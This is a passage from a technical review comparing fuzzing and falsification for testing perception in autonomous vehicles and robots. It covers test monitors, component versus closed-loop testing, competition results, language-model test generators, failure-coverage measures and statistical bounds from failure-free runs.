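Kapoor and colleagues first tested the method on a simple simulated car whose true position they knew. In 98.6 per cent of frames, the monitor was right about whether the car had reached its goal. Precision (0.87) and recall (0.83) are more informative, because the paper's other figures imply that the car was at the goal in only about 5 per cent of frames, so a monitor that always output "no" would have been right about 95 per cent of the time. The method for choosing a cautious threshold raised recall to 0.93 and lowered precision to 0.79.

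On three simulated tasks for robot arms, the monitor had an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.817 out of 1. Two other methods based on embeddings scored 0.790 and 0.751. The monitor's scores ranged from 0.593 on sorting blocks by colour to 0.961 on picking and placing an object. With the cautious threshold, its average was 0.789, so it no longer outperformed the better of the other two methods.

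The results on recordings of real robots are mixed. On five recordings, the monitor scored 0.813 on average and a vision-language model scored 0.390, but the vision-language model was a small one from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models. In a further test on 15 recordings, the monitor had to recognise when the robot had released an object. It reported a release in nearly every frame, and only 16 per cent of those reports were right, because an open gripper approaching an object looks much like one that has just released it.

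The monitor still got the order of grasping and releasing right in all 15 recordings. However, the researchers had selected recordings that contained a grasp followed by a release, so a monitor that always reported this order would have done equally well.

None of these experiments involved traffic. The encoder is also a neural network with its own weaknesses. If it gives an orange car and a traffic cone similar embeddings, the monitor may miss the confusion the tester is looking for.

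### Formulas in fuzzers and scores in falsifiers

Both methods can use more than one kind of monitor. Sayom and Garcia (2025), in *Property-Guided Cyber-Physical Reduction and Surrogation for Safety Analysis in Robotic Vehicles*, gave a fuzzer a signal temporal logic formula that required a drone's parachute to open within a set time whenever the battery ran low in flight. A bug in the controller blocked the parachute outside a certain range of altitudes. The formula was false in 80 of 200 runs before the bug was repaired, and in none of 200 afterward. This drone had no perception component, but a fuzzer could use a formula about detections in the same way. Sayom and Garcia call their search both fuzzing and falsification.

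Falsifiers are just as flexible. VerifAI's Bayesian optimisation can use any objective the user provides, including the network's loss, which measures how far the output is from the true label. VerifAI's documentation also shows a temporal-logic falsifier that picks its tests at random, so it differs little from a fuzzer that checks its results against a formula.

The remaining difference is what each method needs from the monitor, and when. A fuzzer can work with a yes-or-no verdict, even one the tester derives from the stored traces afterwards. To do better than random sampling, a falsifier needs a graded score before it chooses the second test.

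Spatio-temporal perception logic returns only true or false, and Hekmatnejad and colleagues leave a graded version to future work. Their rules are therefore better suited to fuzzing, or to checking recorded drives, than to falsification. Embedding temporal logic provides a numerical score, but a search for lower scores may find images that cause errors in the encoder rather than in the network under test.

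The simulator's ground truth works for both fuzz testing and falsification, because a tester can count wrong detections or use the size of an error as the score. In simulation, it is the best of these monitors for deciding whether the network was wrong, but it doesn't show whether the error would have affected the car.

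## When a perception error endangers the whole system

One detector can be more dangerous than another with the same error rate. Suppose two detectors each miss an obstacle in 2 per cent of camera frames, but one misses single frames at random and the other misses 25 consecutive frames in every 1,250. Both would get the same score in a test on separate images.

Now put each detector in a car that drives at 15 metres per second with a camera that takes 25 frames a second, so the car covers 0.6 metres per frame. An obstacle comes into view 25 metres ahead. The car brakes at 6 m/s² from the first frame in which the detector reports the obstacle, and it needs 15²/(2 × 6) = 18.75 metres to stop. If the obstacle comes into view just as a miss begins, the outcomes are:

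| | One random missed frame | 25 missed frames in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 0.04 s | 1 s |
| Distance covered before braking | 0.6 m | 15 m |
| Distance left for braking | 24.4 m | 10 m |
| Outcome | stops 5.65 m short | hits the obstacle at about 37 km/h |

The first detector would have to miss 11 frames in a row to cause a collision, and the probability of that is 0.02¹¹, or about one in five quintillion. The second causes a collision if the obstacle comes into view during the first 15 of its 25 blind frames. If the blind period falls at random, the probability is 15/1,250, or 1.2 per cent. But a long lapse probably has a cause, such as low sun after a particular bend, so it may recur whenever the car takes that bend at that hour.

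### Testing the component or the closed loop

Researchers disagree about whether to test the perception component by itself or in the closed loop. Component tests are much faster. One simulated drive took up to 30 minutes in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021), compared with about a second for a DeepXplore test.

Component tests also locate the fault. If a network misses the cones in a known image, the engineer knows that the network needs repair. After a simulated crash, the engineer still has to find out whether the network, the controller or their combination caused it. A missed cone is also still an error if the manufacturer puts the same network in a heavier car, while a closed-loop result applies only to the car in the simulator.

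Supporters of closed-loop tests reply that many component errors do no harm. *MoDitector* (2025) describes an experiment that added random noise to the outputs of a driving system's perception, prediction and planning modules. With moderate noise, the whole system's failure rate was at most 17 per cent. An engineer could not tell from component results alone which errors were harmful. Errors that look too small to matter in a component test can also add up during a drive. Elimelech and colleagues therefore consider it inadequate to verify a network in isolation when the requirement applies to the whole system.

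### Searching only where perception matters

*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) combines the two kinds of test. The method first simulates the system without the real network to find where perception affects the outcome, then tests the network only there.

Their example is an automatic braking system in a car that approaches a stationary vehicle. A radar measures the distance up to 30 metres. Beyond that, the system depends on a camera and an image classifier to detect the vehicle and trigger a warning. The requirement is that the distance never falls to zero. Each run starts at a speed between 0 and 40 mph and a distance between 0 and 60 metres. The method works like this:

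1. Replace the classifier with a perfect one and simulate many combinations of speed and distance. A collision here happens even with correct classification, so a better classifier would not prevent it.
2. Simulate the same combinations with a classifier that is always wrong.
3. Select the combinations that were safe with the perfect classifier and unsafe with the always-wrong one. In this "region of uncertainty", the outcome depends on the classifier.
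4. Generate images that match this region, and look for ones that the real classifier gets wrong.
5. Simulate the complete system with those images. If none of them leads to a counterexample, update the region and return to step 4.

The set *U*⁺ contains the combinations that are safe with the perfect classifier, and *U*⁻ contains those that are safe with the always-wrong one. The region of uncertainty, *U*⁺ \ *U*⁻, is everything in *U*⁺ that is not in *U*⁻. The first three steps need no images, so the program searches over the values of only two numbers instead of every possible image.

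For step 4, Dreossi and colleagues varied three semantic features of a picture of a car on a desert road: the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. They ran two image classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3, on 1,000 evenly spread combinations, and fitted a simple function to the results to predict how each network would classify the combinations in between. On 300 new pictures, the predictions were wrong 8.7 per cent of the time for AlexNet and 17.3 per cent for Inception-v3. Inception-v3 recognised the car more often. AlexNet tended to miss it in the middle of the road but recognise it in either lane.

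They used this weakness of AlexNet to choose pictures for the closed-loop simulations:

| Starting speed | Starting distance | Position of the stationary car | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | middle | −24.60 |
| 27 mph | 45 m | middle | −23.86 |
| 27 mph | 45 m | right | 9.09 |
| 31 mph | 56 m | middle | −24.38 |
| 31 mph | 56 m | left | 12.41 |

The values are distances in metres, so the simulated car evidently kept going through the obstacle in the failed runs. The runs at 27 and 31 mph are good evidence that the misclassification caused the collision, because only the stationary car's sideways position changed, and the tested car stopped in time when AlexNet recognised the stationary car. The VerifAI experiment with the orange car had no such comparison.

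Other misclassifications did no harm. In three more candidates from the region of uncertainty, including one at 28 mph and 50 metres, the car ended up 7 to 10 metres from the obstacle. Inception-v3 also failed to recognise a car in one picture surrounded by correctly classified ones, but that car was less than 5 metres away, where the braking system uses the radar and ignores the classifier. A test of the classifier alone would have counted this error the same as a harmful one.

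In the journal version, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2019) added a network that detects cows on the road in a driving simulator. The network classified 95 per cent of its validation images correctly. They skipped the simulations with perfect and always-wrong classifiers, searched directly for images that the network got wrong, and used these in simulated drives. Most of these images led to a collision with the cow, though they give no count.

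The networks are old, so their specific errors reveal little about current ones. Dreossi and colleagues also don't report how many simulations the method saves compared with ordinary falsification. The method can miss failures, because an always-wrong classifier isn't necessarily the worst case. A classifier that detects the obstacle in some frames and loses it in others might make a car brake and release repeatedly. If the car is safe at a certain speed and distance with both the perfect and the always-wrong classifier, the method excludes that combination, even if intermittent detection would cause a crash there.

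### Recorded images compared with driving

Several studies have measured how often component tests and closed-loop tests agree. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2019) tested two networks in 50 simulated scenarios. The component and closed-loop results disagreed in 44 per cent of scenarios for one network and 34 per cent for the other. The 2021 study added a third network and used 90 scenarios with varied roads, weather and traffic. All three networks turn camera images directly into a steering angle, so they also do part of the controller's work.

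For the component test, which they call offline testing, they compared the network's steering angle for each recorded image with the correct angle that the simulator computed from the road. The network failed if its average error was at least 2.5 degrees. For the closed-loop test, or online testing, the network steered the car through the same scenario and failed if the car strayed about a metre or more from the centre of its lane. The table gives the number of scenarios with each combination of results:

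| Network | Passed both | Failed only online | Failed only offline | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

The car strayed too far in 224 of the 270 drives, and the offline test had flagged only 74 of these. The offline test also flagged two drives in which the car stayed within the limit, but both were borderline cases in which the road ended before the car could drift past it.

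Ul Haq and colleagues attribute the difference to small errors that add up during a drive but not in an offline test, where the car is back in its proper place for every image. A car heading one degree off course drifts a metre sideways in 57 metres, or about seven seconds at 30 km/h. In one scenario, the network's error stayed below one degree in every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of the lane.

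They also tried to find conditions under which the offline test would be enough. They used a program to search for rules in the results of more than 700 scenarios, which took about 350 hours to simulate. The rules were based on features such as road shape and weather, and none predicted agreement with more than 71 per cent accuracy. Disagreement was easier to predict in one case, since Autumn's two results differed in 95 per cent of the scenarios with curved roads.

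Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) repeated the 2019 comparison in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems* and reached the opposite conclusion. They objected that the network and the simulator's autopilot take different paths, so the autopilot's steering angles are a poor standard for judging the network just before it leaves the road. They also objected to averaging the error over a whole drive, because a long stretch of good steering can hide a few seconds of bad steering.

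They therefore looked only at the 63 images from the last three seconds before the car left the road. For each one, they found the most similar image in the training data and used the human driver's steering angle there as the correct answer. They tested the networks Autumn and Chauffeur in a simulator and on a small radio-controlled car with an 11-metre track. They used 36 scenarios for each network: 18 in which artificial noise, blur or bad weather in the images made the car leave the road, and 18 of normal driving.

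In the simulator, the offline and online results agreed in 94 per cent of the scenarios for Autumn and 100 per cent for Chauffeur. On the physical car, they agreed in 83 and 86 per cent. Most of the disagreements on the physical car were false alarms, in which the network steered differently from the human driver but stayed on the road.

Stocco and colleagues show convincingly that averaging hides errors. When they averaged over whole drives in the simulator, the offline test missed at least eight of the 18 failures for each network. However, their method can't replace driving, because it uses images from the failed drive and requires knowing when the car left the road. It shows that large steering errors usually come just before a failure, which is useful for diagnosis, but not that a test on previously recorded images would have predicted the failure. The artificial disturbances may also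 have caused larger and more sudden errors than the slow drift in the original study.

Stocco and colleagues also cite an earlier simulator study by Codevilla and colleagues, who found that two networks with similar prediction errors could differ substantially in how well they drove.

### Disturbances on a full-size car

Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, made the comparison on a full-size Volkswagen. They altered camera images and lidar scans in 72 ways, for example by adding rain, blur or noise. They applied each disturbance to recorded data first. If the car's computer could produce it fast enough, they then applied it to live sensor data while the car drove itself at 20 km/h along a public street with parked cars. They tested a network that steers from camera images and a system that detects objects with lidar, plans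 a path around them and follows it.

For the camera network, steering error on recorded images had a correlation of 0.56 with the failure rate on the road, but none of the five disturbances with the largest errors was among the five with the highest failure rates. For the lidar system, lost detections had a correlation of 0.40 with failures, and two of the five disturbances that lost the most detections were also among the five with the highest failure rates. These overlaps are weak evidence because the study included only 119 test drives, about one for each disturbance and severity, so many disturbances probably tied for the highest failure rate.

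Individual disturbances show the mismatch more clearly. On recorded images, artificial raindrops caused more than three times as much average steering error as a blur that imitates frosted glass. Yet the car completed the route with the heaviest raindrops but oversteered with the three strongest levels of the blur. For the lidar system, one way of thinning out the points removed 26 per cent of the detections in the recorded data, and the car still completed its route. Uniform noise removed fewer than 6 per cent, but at one noise level the car collided after a tenth of the route.

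In the lidar drives, parked vehicles briefly disappeared from the list of detections and then reappeared. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that even a brief gap could cause a collision, and that repeated gaps could prevent the planner from settling on a stable path, but they did not test this separately. If they are right, isolated misses can be more dangerous for a planner that recalculates the path from the latest detections than in the braking example, where the car keeps braking after the first detection.

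The study used one car on one street, and the camera network was trained on the same street. The study is still better evidence about real cars than the earlier studies, which used a simulator or a radio-controlled car.

### Consequences for fuzzing and falsification

A tester who fuzzes only the component can still use information about the whole car. In the braking example, the car avoids a collision as long as the detector misses no more than 10 consecutive frames after the obstacle comes into view. The limit is 41 frames at 10 metres per second and only one frame at 17. To check such a limit, a fuzzer has to generate short sequences instead of separate images, and the tester can write the limit as a formula in one of the perception logics. The limit depends on the brakes and on how far ahead the obstacle comes into view, so the tester has to recalculate it for each type of car. It covers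 only late braking, not errors that add up, as in a gradual drift out of the lane.

An environment model can include the car's speed and its distance to the obstacle, so the tester can distinguish a missed car at 40 metres, which may lead to a crash, from one at 5 metres that the radar will detect anyway. A fuzzer that only alters photos usually lacks this information, so it has to treat both errors alike.

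Falsification of the whole system has a different weakness. Its score depends on how the car behaves, so the search tends to ignore perception errors that the controller or another sensor, such as radar, compensates for. This saves effort as long as the compensation works, but the tester learns little about what would happen if the radar failed, unless the search can also simulate that failure.

The search may also find mostly failures unrelated to perception. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) uses a mathematical model in which perception failures are rare. With the chosen probabilities, safety depended mainly on how often the driving policy, the software that decides what the car does, failed after a correct detection. A falsifier that looks for any violation could use all its simulation runs on such cases. Dreossi and colleagues simulate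 the system with a perfect classifier to identify these cases in advance, so the search can leave them out.

The same idea helps diagnose a single counterexample. The tester can rerun it with the objects' true positions in place of the network's output. If the car now satisfies the requirement, the perception error contributed to the failure. If the car still violates it, better perception alone would not have prevented this failure.

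## Whether guided search finds more failures, and more kinds of failure

Supporters of falsification argue that a search guided by scores needs far fewer simulations than random sampling to find a failure. Supporters of fuzzing reply that this helps little if the search keeps finding the same failure. There is much more evidence about the number of simulations than about the variety of failures, and most of that evidence comes from systems without a camera.

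### Ten attempts of 1,500 simulations

ARCH-COMP is a yearly competition in which research groups run their falsification tools on the same simulated systems and temporal-logic requirements. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives results for seven tools, and *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives results for eight. The rules called for ten attempts to violate each requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per attempt. Both reports include uniform random sampling, which gives every permitted input value the same probability and doesn't use any scores.

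The table shows some results from 2026 for a simulated car with an automatic transmission. A test consists of throttle and brake settings that can change every five seconds. Each number is the average number of simulations needed to find a violation, counting only successful attempts. All ten attempts succeeded unless otherwise noted in the table.

| Requirement | Random sampling | Bayesian optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Language model |
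|---|---|---|---|---|
| The speed stays below 120 for 20 seconds | no violation | 1,131.7 (5 of 10) | 30.7 | 1 |
| The engine speed stays below 4,750 for 10 seconds | 18.8 | 13.7 | 20.7 | 1 |
| After a shift into fourth gear, the car stays in it for 2.5 seconds | 47.9 | 37.4 | 23.3 | 161 |
| If the engine speed stays below 3,000 for 30 seconds, the car's speed stays below 50 for the first 8 | 472.2 | 782.2 (6 of 10) | 53.3 | 316.7 (9 of 10) |

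The Bayesian optimiser is part of Ψ-TaLiRo, the Python version of S-TaLiRo. The reinforcement-learning tool, CRLFal, trains a neural network to choose the next throttle and brake settings while the simulated car is moving, so it gets feedback during a run as well as at the end. The language-model tool, GLLMPro, prompts GPT-5 with the formula and the scores of earlier tests to generate new tests.

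Random sampling found no violations of the speed limit in 15,000 tests. To exceed 120 within 20 seconds, the car needs nearly full throttle and almost no braking throughout. A test has four throttle settings and four brake settings for those 20 seconds. If every throttle setting had to be in the top fifth of its range and every brake setting in the bottom fifth, only about one random test in 390,000 would qualify. A score helps here because it falls with every small gain in speed.

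A sensible score doesn't guarantee that the search will find a violation. ATheNA, another competitor, combines the robustness value with a score that its developers write by hand for each requirement. For the speed limit, the handwritten score rewards high throttle and light braking, yet ATheNA found no violation in any attempt in either year.

The figures for Bayesian optimisation are weak evidence about whether guidance helps. The tool draws 100 tests before it starts to optimise, so its averages of 13.7 and 37.4 mostly reflect that initial sample. It also had only 1,500 simulations for all ten of this car's requirements, although the rules allowed 1,500 for each. Part-X, another search method in the same toolbox, found a violation of the speed limit in all ten attempts and needed 30.5 simulations on average.

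The way inputs are allowed to vary can matter more than the search method. In a second format, each group chooses the shape of the inputs. The Ψ-TaLiRo group joined the throttle and brake settings with smooth curves, and its Bayesian optimiser found a violation of the fourth-gear requirement in only six of ten attempts, after 1,008.3 simulations on average. Random sampling found one in three attempts with these curves, compared with all ten when the settings could jump.

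FReaK was the most successful tool in the second format in 2025. It fits a simple linear model to the simulations so far, finds the input with the lowest score in that model, runs it in the real simulator and refits the model. It broke the speed limit in all ten attempts, after 4.8 simulations on average. But random sampling needed 7.6 simulations to violate the engine-speed requirement, fewer than every method except FReaK (2.1) and Part-X (6.7). On one requirement for a line of five cars, random sampling had the lowest average of any method, 28.5 simulations. Khandait and colleagues declined to name a winner in 2025 and 2026.

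The competition's systems include a fuel controller, a pacemaker and an F-16 that must avoid hitting the ground, but none contains a camera. Some contain neural networks, but these process a few numbers, such as the position of a magnet, rather than images. The results are therefore good evidence about optimisers but only indirect evidence about finding perception errors.

### A language model that proposes the tests

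In September 2026, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compared their own tool, LLM-Falsifier, with the 2025 competition results. The tool gives a language model the formula, the names of the inputs and outputs, and the ten most recent tests. For each test, the model also gets the score, some output values, and the moment in the run that determined the score. The model then proposes one new test.

LLM-Falsifier ranked first on 14 of 21 requirements, including two ties. On six of them, the first test it proposed violated the requirement in every run. It also did well on some harder problems, such as the last requirement in the table above, which it violated after 4.7 simulations on average, compared with 251.3 for random sampling in the same competition format.

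Many of the 21 requirements are not hard to violate, however. Random sampling succeeded in all ten attempts on 12 of them and in some attempts on three more. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues list zero successes for the other six, but according to Khandait and colleagues, nobody ran random sampling on four of those in this format. Random sampling is therefore known to have failed every time on only two requirements, the speed limit and one about the gap between two cars.

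The language model also sometimes did much worse than random sampling. One requirement concerns how quickly a controller moves a magnet to a new position. Random sampling found a violation in all ten runs, after 38.6 simulations on average. At that rate, 100 random tests would include at least one violation about 93 per cent of the time. LLM-Falsifier, which stopped after 100 simulations to save money, found a violation in only one run out of ten. It never found a violation of two of the gear requirements, for which many different tests get the same score.

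Much of its success comes from the names of the inputs. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues first listed the ten throttle and brake settings only by number and left out the formula. The model found inputs that broke the speed limit in nine of ten runs, after an average of 25.2 simulations. When they added the names and the formula, it succeeded in all ten runs, after an average of 1.4 simulations.

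The language models may have seen these problems in training, since the transmission model has been public for about a decade. This may have helped, but general knowledge of driving is also enough to suggest trying full throttle first. Such knowledge might not help as much with perception. A language model can suggest low sun, heavy rain or a pedestrian in dark clothes, but it has no obvious way to predict that a particular network confuses orange cars with traffic cones.

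### Searching for errors in images

Guided search has had clearer success on a robot that takes laptops apart. The robot, which the Danish Technological Institute is developing to refurbish old laptops, uses an object detector to find the screws. In *Search-Based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software*, Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues (2026) tested three versions of this detector with a method called PROBE.

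PROBE adds a soft-edged patch of colour to a photo. Seven numbers describe the patch: two for its position, one for its radius, one for how gradually it fades, and three for how much it changes the red, green and blue values. The search tries to lower three quantities at once:

- the detector's confidence in the correct objects
- the overlap between the detected boxes and the true ones
- the size and strength of the patch

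The guided search uses an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the best patches, combines and mutates them, and repeats this for 500 generations of 40 patches. Random search got the same 20,000 evaluations per run, and each method ran ten times. A failure was a missed object, a wrong class, a misplaced box or several conflicting detections of one object.

| Training images of the detector | Failure rate with PROBE | Failure rate with random search |
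|---|---|---|
| Screws only | 26.3% | 9.9% |
| Screws and objects that are not screws | 23.3% | 6.4% |
| The same, with screw fixtures | 10.4% | 1.5% |

The advantage was largest for the third detector, which failed least often. PROBE also found failures using weaker or smaller patches, which are closer to what a scratch or a change of light might cause.

These rates describe the patches each method kept at the end, at most 40 per photo and run. They don't measure how many evaluations either method needed to find its first failure. The photos also came from the detectors' training data. On 25 separate photos, PROBE's failure rates rose to 42.9, 37.3 and 15.2 per cent, still above random search's 24.3, 11.8 and 0.7 per cent.

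In *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers*, Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2020) reached the opposite conclusion about search, partly because they measured time. They trained a generative network to produce new images of handwritten digits and clothing from 32 numbers and a label. Random sampling drew the 32 numbers from the distribution the generator relies on. The search adjusted them to find images that made the classifier uncertain, while favoring images close to typical ones. Both methods ran until they had 1,000 images that the classifier got wrong. People then discarded images that did not look like their label.

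| | Digits, search | Digits, random | Clothing, search | Clothing, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,324 | 300,256 | 3,617 | 12,128 |
| Time | 17 min 50 s | 5 min 42 s | 23 min 13 s | 6 min 57 s |
| Valid failures among the 1,000 | 310 | 663 | 542 | 687 |

The search was 90 times as efficient per image on digits and over three times as efficient on clothing, where failures were more common to begin with. It was still less efficient per unit of time, because estimating the classifier's uncertainty takes far longer than classifying an image once.

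Slightly more time per test would have reversed this result for the digits. Suppose each generated image also needed *c* seconds of simulation. Random sampling would take 342 + 300,256*c* seconds to find its 1,000 failures, and the search would take 1,070 + 3,324*c*. The two are equal when *c* is about 0.0025 seconds. If only valid failures count, that value rises to about 0.007 seconds, which is still far less than a simulated drive takes. The calculation assumes that the search can estimate uncertainty from the network alone, whereas a search that uses a robustness value has to simulate every candidate.

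The two studies are therefore compatible. Search found more failures per test in both, and it was slower in the 2020 study because each test took so little time to run. The lower share of valid images is a more serious problem. A search for images that confuse a network tends to find images that confuse people too, so someone has to check the images before counting them as errors.

### Measuring how varied the failures are

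None of these comparisons shows whether guided search finds different failures than random sampling does. A competition attempt succeeds once the tool finds one counterexample, so further counterexamples don't count. Isaku and colleagues sorted PROBE's failures by type but did not sort those from random search. PROBE's failures were mostly wrong classes for two of the detectors and mostly misplaced boxes for the third.

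To compare the variety of failures, a tester needs a measure of coverage that gives little credit for near-duplicates. Sheikhi and colleagues defined one for CPSFuzz, their fuzzer for simulated racing cars. The tester first chooses a quantity to cover, such as how far around the track a crash happened, from 0 to 100 per cent. Each crash then puts a bell curve with an area of 1 at its place on this scale, and the score is the area under the outline of all the curves:

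score = ∫ max over all crashes *i* of *N*(*b*; *p*ᵢ, σ²) d*b*,

where *p*ᵢ is the place of crash *i*, σ is the width of the curves, *N* is the normal distribution, and the integral runs over the whole scale.

In their example, the curves for crashes at 20 and 60 hardly overlap, so the score is 2.0. A third crash at 25 raises it to only 2.595, because its curve largely overlaps with the one at 20. An exact repeat of an earlier crash adds nothing. Two curves of equal width σ whose centres are a distance *d* apart together cover an area of 2Φ(*d*/2σ), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*. The example fits σ = 3, since 2Φ(5/6) is 1.595 and the crash at 60 adds 1.

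The width determines which crashes count as similar. With a width of 1, the third crash would have raised the score to about 2.99, almost as much as a crash on the far side of the track would have. Sheikhi and colleagues report that changing the width changed all the scores but not how the fuzzers ranked.

They compared four fuzzers, which changed the cars' speeds to make them hit each other or the edge of the track. Atheris is a fuzzer for Python programs that tries to reach new code. Hypothesis is a property-based tool, which means that the tester states a property, here "no collisions", and the tool generates inputs to violate it. The other two were CPSFuzz and purely random inputs. Each fuzzer ran five times for a million time steps, or about 2.8 hours of simulated driving. These are the median results:

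| Fuzzer | Tests | Tests with a crash | Coverage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPSFuzz | 361 | 47.48% | 21.06 |
| Random | 499 | 84.36% | 16.34 |
| Hypothesis | 562 | 89.50% | 13.54 |
| Atheris | 635 | 44.09% | 3.28 |

Hypothesis caused the most crashes, around 500, but they covered less of the track than the roughly 420 crashes from random testing. CPSFuzz caused only about 170 crashes, but they covered the most track. With a width of 1, crashes everywhere on the track would give a score of about 40, and CPSFuzz scored roughly half of that.

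CPSFuzz did better because it keeps tests in which no car crashes. It picks one of these, finds the part of the track with the lowest coverage, and changes only the commands for that part, so the cars still drive safely up to it. Random inputs and Hypothesis found crashes mainly in the first 40 per cent of the track, probably because most of their cars never got much further. Atheris found crashes only in the first 15 per cent. It shuffles bits and bytes, which Sheikhi and colleagues consider too fine a change to affect a car's driving usefully.

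The order of the fuzzers depends partly on the measure. An older method groups nearby crashes into clusters and counts the clusters plus any isolated crashes. By this count, CPSFuzz found 12 distinct failures, Hypothesis 8, random testing 4 and Atheris 1, so Hypothesis moves ahead of random testing. This method is clearly flawed because a new crash between two clusters can merge them and lower the count. Still, the different ranking casts doubt on the result that random testing covers more than a property-based tool.

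The comparison also favours CPSFuzz, since its search is designed to raise the same score that the researchers used to judge it. A more important limitation is that the location of a crash does not identify its cause. One faulty braking rule could cause crashes all around the track, and two unrelated faults could cause crashes at the same bend. For a perception component, the tester could apply the score to the position of the sun or the colour of an obstacle, which are closer to the causes of failure.

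Sheikhi and colleagues show that a search for variety can find more of it than random testing does. They did not include a falsifier, so their study does not show that falsification finds fewer kinds of failure than fuzzing. A fair test would give both methods the same number of simulations, let the falsifier continue after each counterexample, and count the distinct causes of failure.

### Searches for failures that are also new

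Several tools try to combine the two aims. In FalsifAI, a falsifier for systems with neural-network controllers, an outer loop uses coverage to look for inputs that activate the controller's neurons in new ways over time. An inner loop starts from those inputs and tries to lower the robustness value, as an ordinary falsifier would. The search therefore starts from many behaviours of the network instead of following one promising direction. However, it relies on neuron activity as a sign of new behaviour, and the evidence for neuron coverage is weak.

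AutoFuzz treats the inputs that a driving simulator accepts as a grammar, so that each scenario it generates is valid, much as the JavaScript grammar kept generated scripts valid. It uses a neural network to predict which scenarios will lead to a traffic violation unlike the earlier ones, and mutates the most promising. Sheikhi and colleagues caution that training a neural network for this purpose can be unstable.

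Part-X, the method that found a speed-limit violation after about 30 simulations, is designed to map all the regions where the system fails. It divides the space of tests into parts, fits a statistical model of the score in each, and keeps dividing the parts it can't yet classify. Such a map would be more useful than a single counterexample to a tester who wants to know whether cones are dangerous at 10 metres, at 14 metres or at both.

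Naziri, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, begin with drives in which nothing went wrong. Their tool, Foresee, looks for near misses in these drives and fuzzes around them:

1. It finds the vehicles and pedestrians that came close to the tested car, and checks whether their paths crossed the car's path or would have done so with slightly different speeds or turns.
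2. It ranks these moments by risk.
3. It cuts a short clip around each of the riskiest moments and rebuilds the traffic as it was at the start of the clip.
4. It changes the nearest road user, for example by replacing a car with a faster model or giving it a random steering angle, and simulates the clip several times.

This approach combines a falsifier's search for small margins with a fuzzer's random variation. It also saves time because each new simulation covers only the dangerous seconds of the drive.

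Naziri and colleagues ran 34,416 simulations in CARLA. Foresee found 38.09 per cent more failures than a version that used an existing failure predictor to choose the risky moments, and found them 1.42 times as fast. Compared with choosing the moments at random, it found 128.70 per cent more failures and was 2.49 times as fast. These gains are relative to a small base, since near misses added at most 6.74 per cent to the failures. The random version picked moments only from existing drives, so the comparison doesn't show that Foresee would outperform a random search of entirely new scenarios.

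DriveFuzz, an established fuzzer for driving software, changes whole scenarios and found about one violation every 19 minutes. When the two tools were combined, Foresee looked for near misses in the drives that had passed under DriveFuzz. Together they exposed up to 93.94 per cent more failures than DriveFuzz alone. This suggests that a fuzzer wastes information when it treats every drive without a collision as equally safe.

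Some of these failures may not be the tested car's fault. If the tool suddenly gives the nearest vehicle a random steering angle, that vehicle may swerve into the car in a way no driver could avoid. The tool also changes other road users but not the light or weather, so it is better suited to finding planning errors than errors that depend on how a scene looks to a camera.

### When guidance pays

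Whether guidance saves time depends on a simple comparison. Suppose that a share *p* of random tests fail and a share *q* of guided tests fail. One simulation takes *s* seconds, and guidance adds *o* seconds per test. Random sampling then takes *s*/*p* seconds per failure on average and guided search takes (*s* + *o*)/*q*, so guidance saves time if

*q*/*p* > 1 + *o*/*s*.

Guided search can save few simulations when failures are common. Random sampling needed 7.6 simulations on average to violate the engine-speed requirement, so even a perfect search could save only 6.6. LLM-Falsifier found the violation on its first try, but each of its steps on the transmission car took 81.8 seconds on average. With the fastest language model, a step took 4.4 seconds including the simulation, so 7.6 random simulations should take no more than about 33 seconds on the same computer. Guided search could save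 far more simulations if only one random test in 100,000 fails.

Guidance is also more worthwhile when simulations are slow. If a drive takes 30 minutes to simulate, spending an extra 82 seconds on guidance lengthens each test by less than 5 per cent, so a search that raises the failure rate by a tenth saves time. The same extra step would almost never be worthwhile for a classifier that takes a thousandth of a second per image.

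The same comparison works for variety if *p* and *q* are the shares of tests that reveal a new kind of failure. The racing cars crashed in 84 per cent of random tests, so guiding the search towards crashes could hardly help. But CPSFuzz's guidance did help find crashes on the later parts of the track, which were rare.

Guided search relies on a score that changes as the inputs get closer to causing a failure. Where the score is flat, as with the gear requirements, guided search can do worse than random search. PROBE avoids flat scores by using the detector's confidence and the overlap of the bounding boxes, which can fall gradually before the detection fails.

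A tester who doesn't know how rare the failures are can begin with 100 or so random tests, as Ψ-TaLiRo's Bayesian optimiser does. If several fail, random sampling may be enough to find more. If none fail but similar tests have similar scores, guidance is worth trying. If the scores barely differ or vary erratically, the tester should improve the score before using more simulations on a search.

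## What a failure rate or a run without failures shows

Suppose a fuzzer and a falsifier each run 1,000 simulations of the car and the cones, and neither finds a crash. Only the fuzzer's result gives an upper limit on how often the car fails, though the falsifier's may seem to be better evidence of safety because it searched harder for a crash. Corso and colleagues consider such a number important for certification. Critics reply that it is too crude for rare failures and depends on assumed probabilities.

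### A thousand tests without a failure

Because a plain fuzzer draws its tests independently from the environment model, a car that fails each test with probability *p* passes *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only one time in twenty:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

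*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

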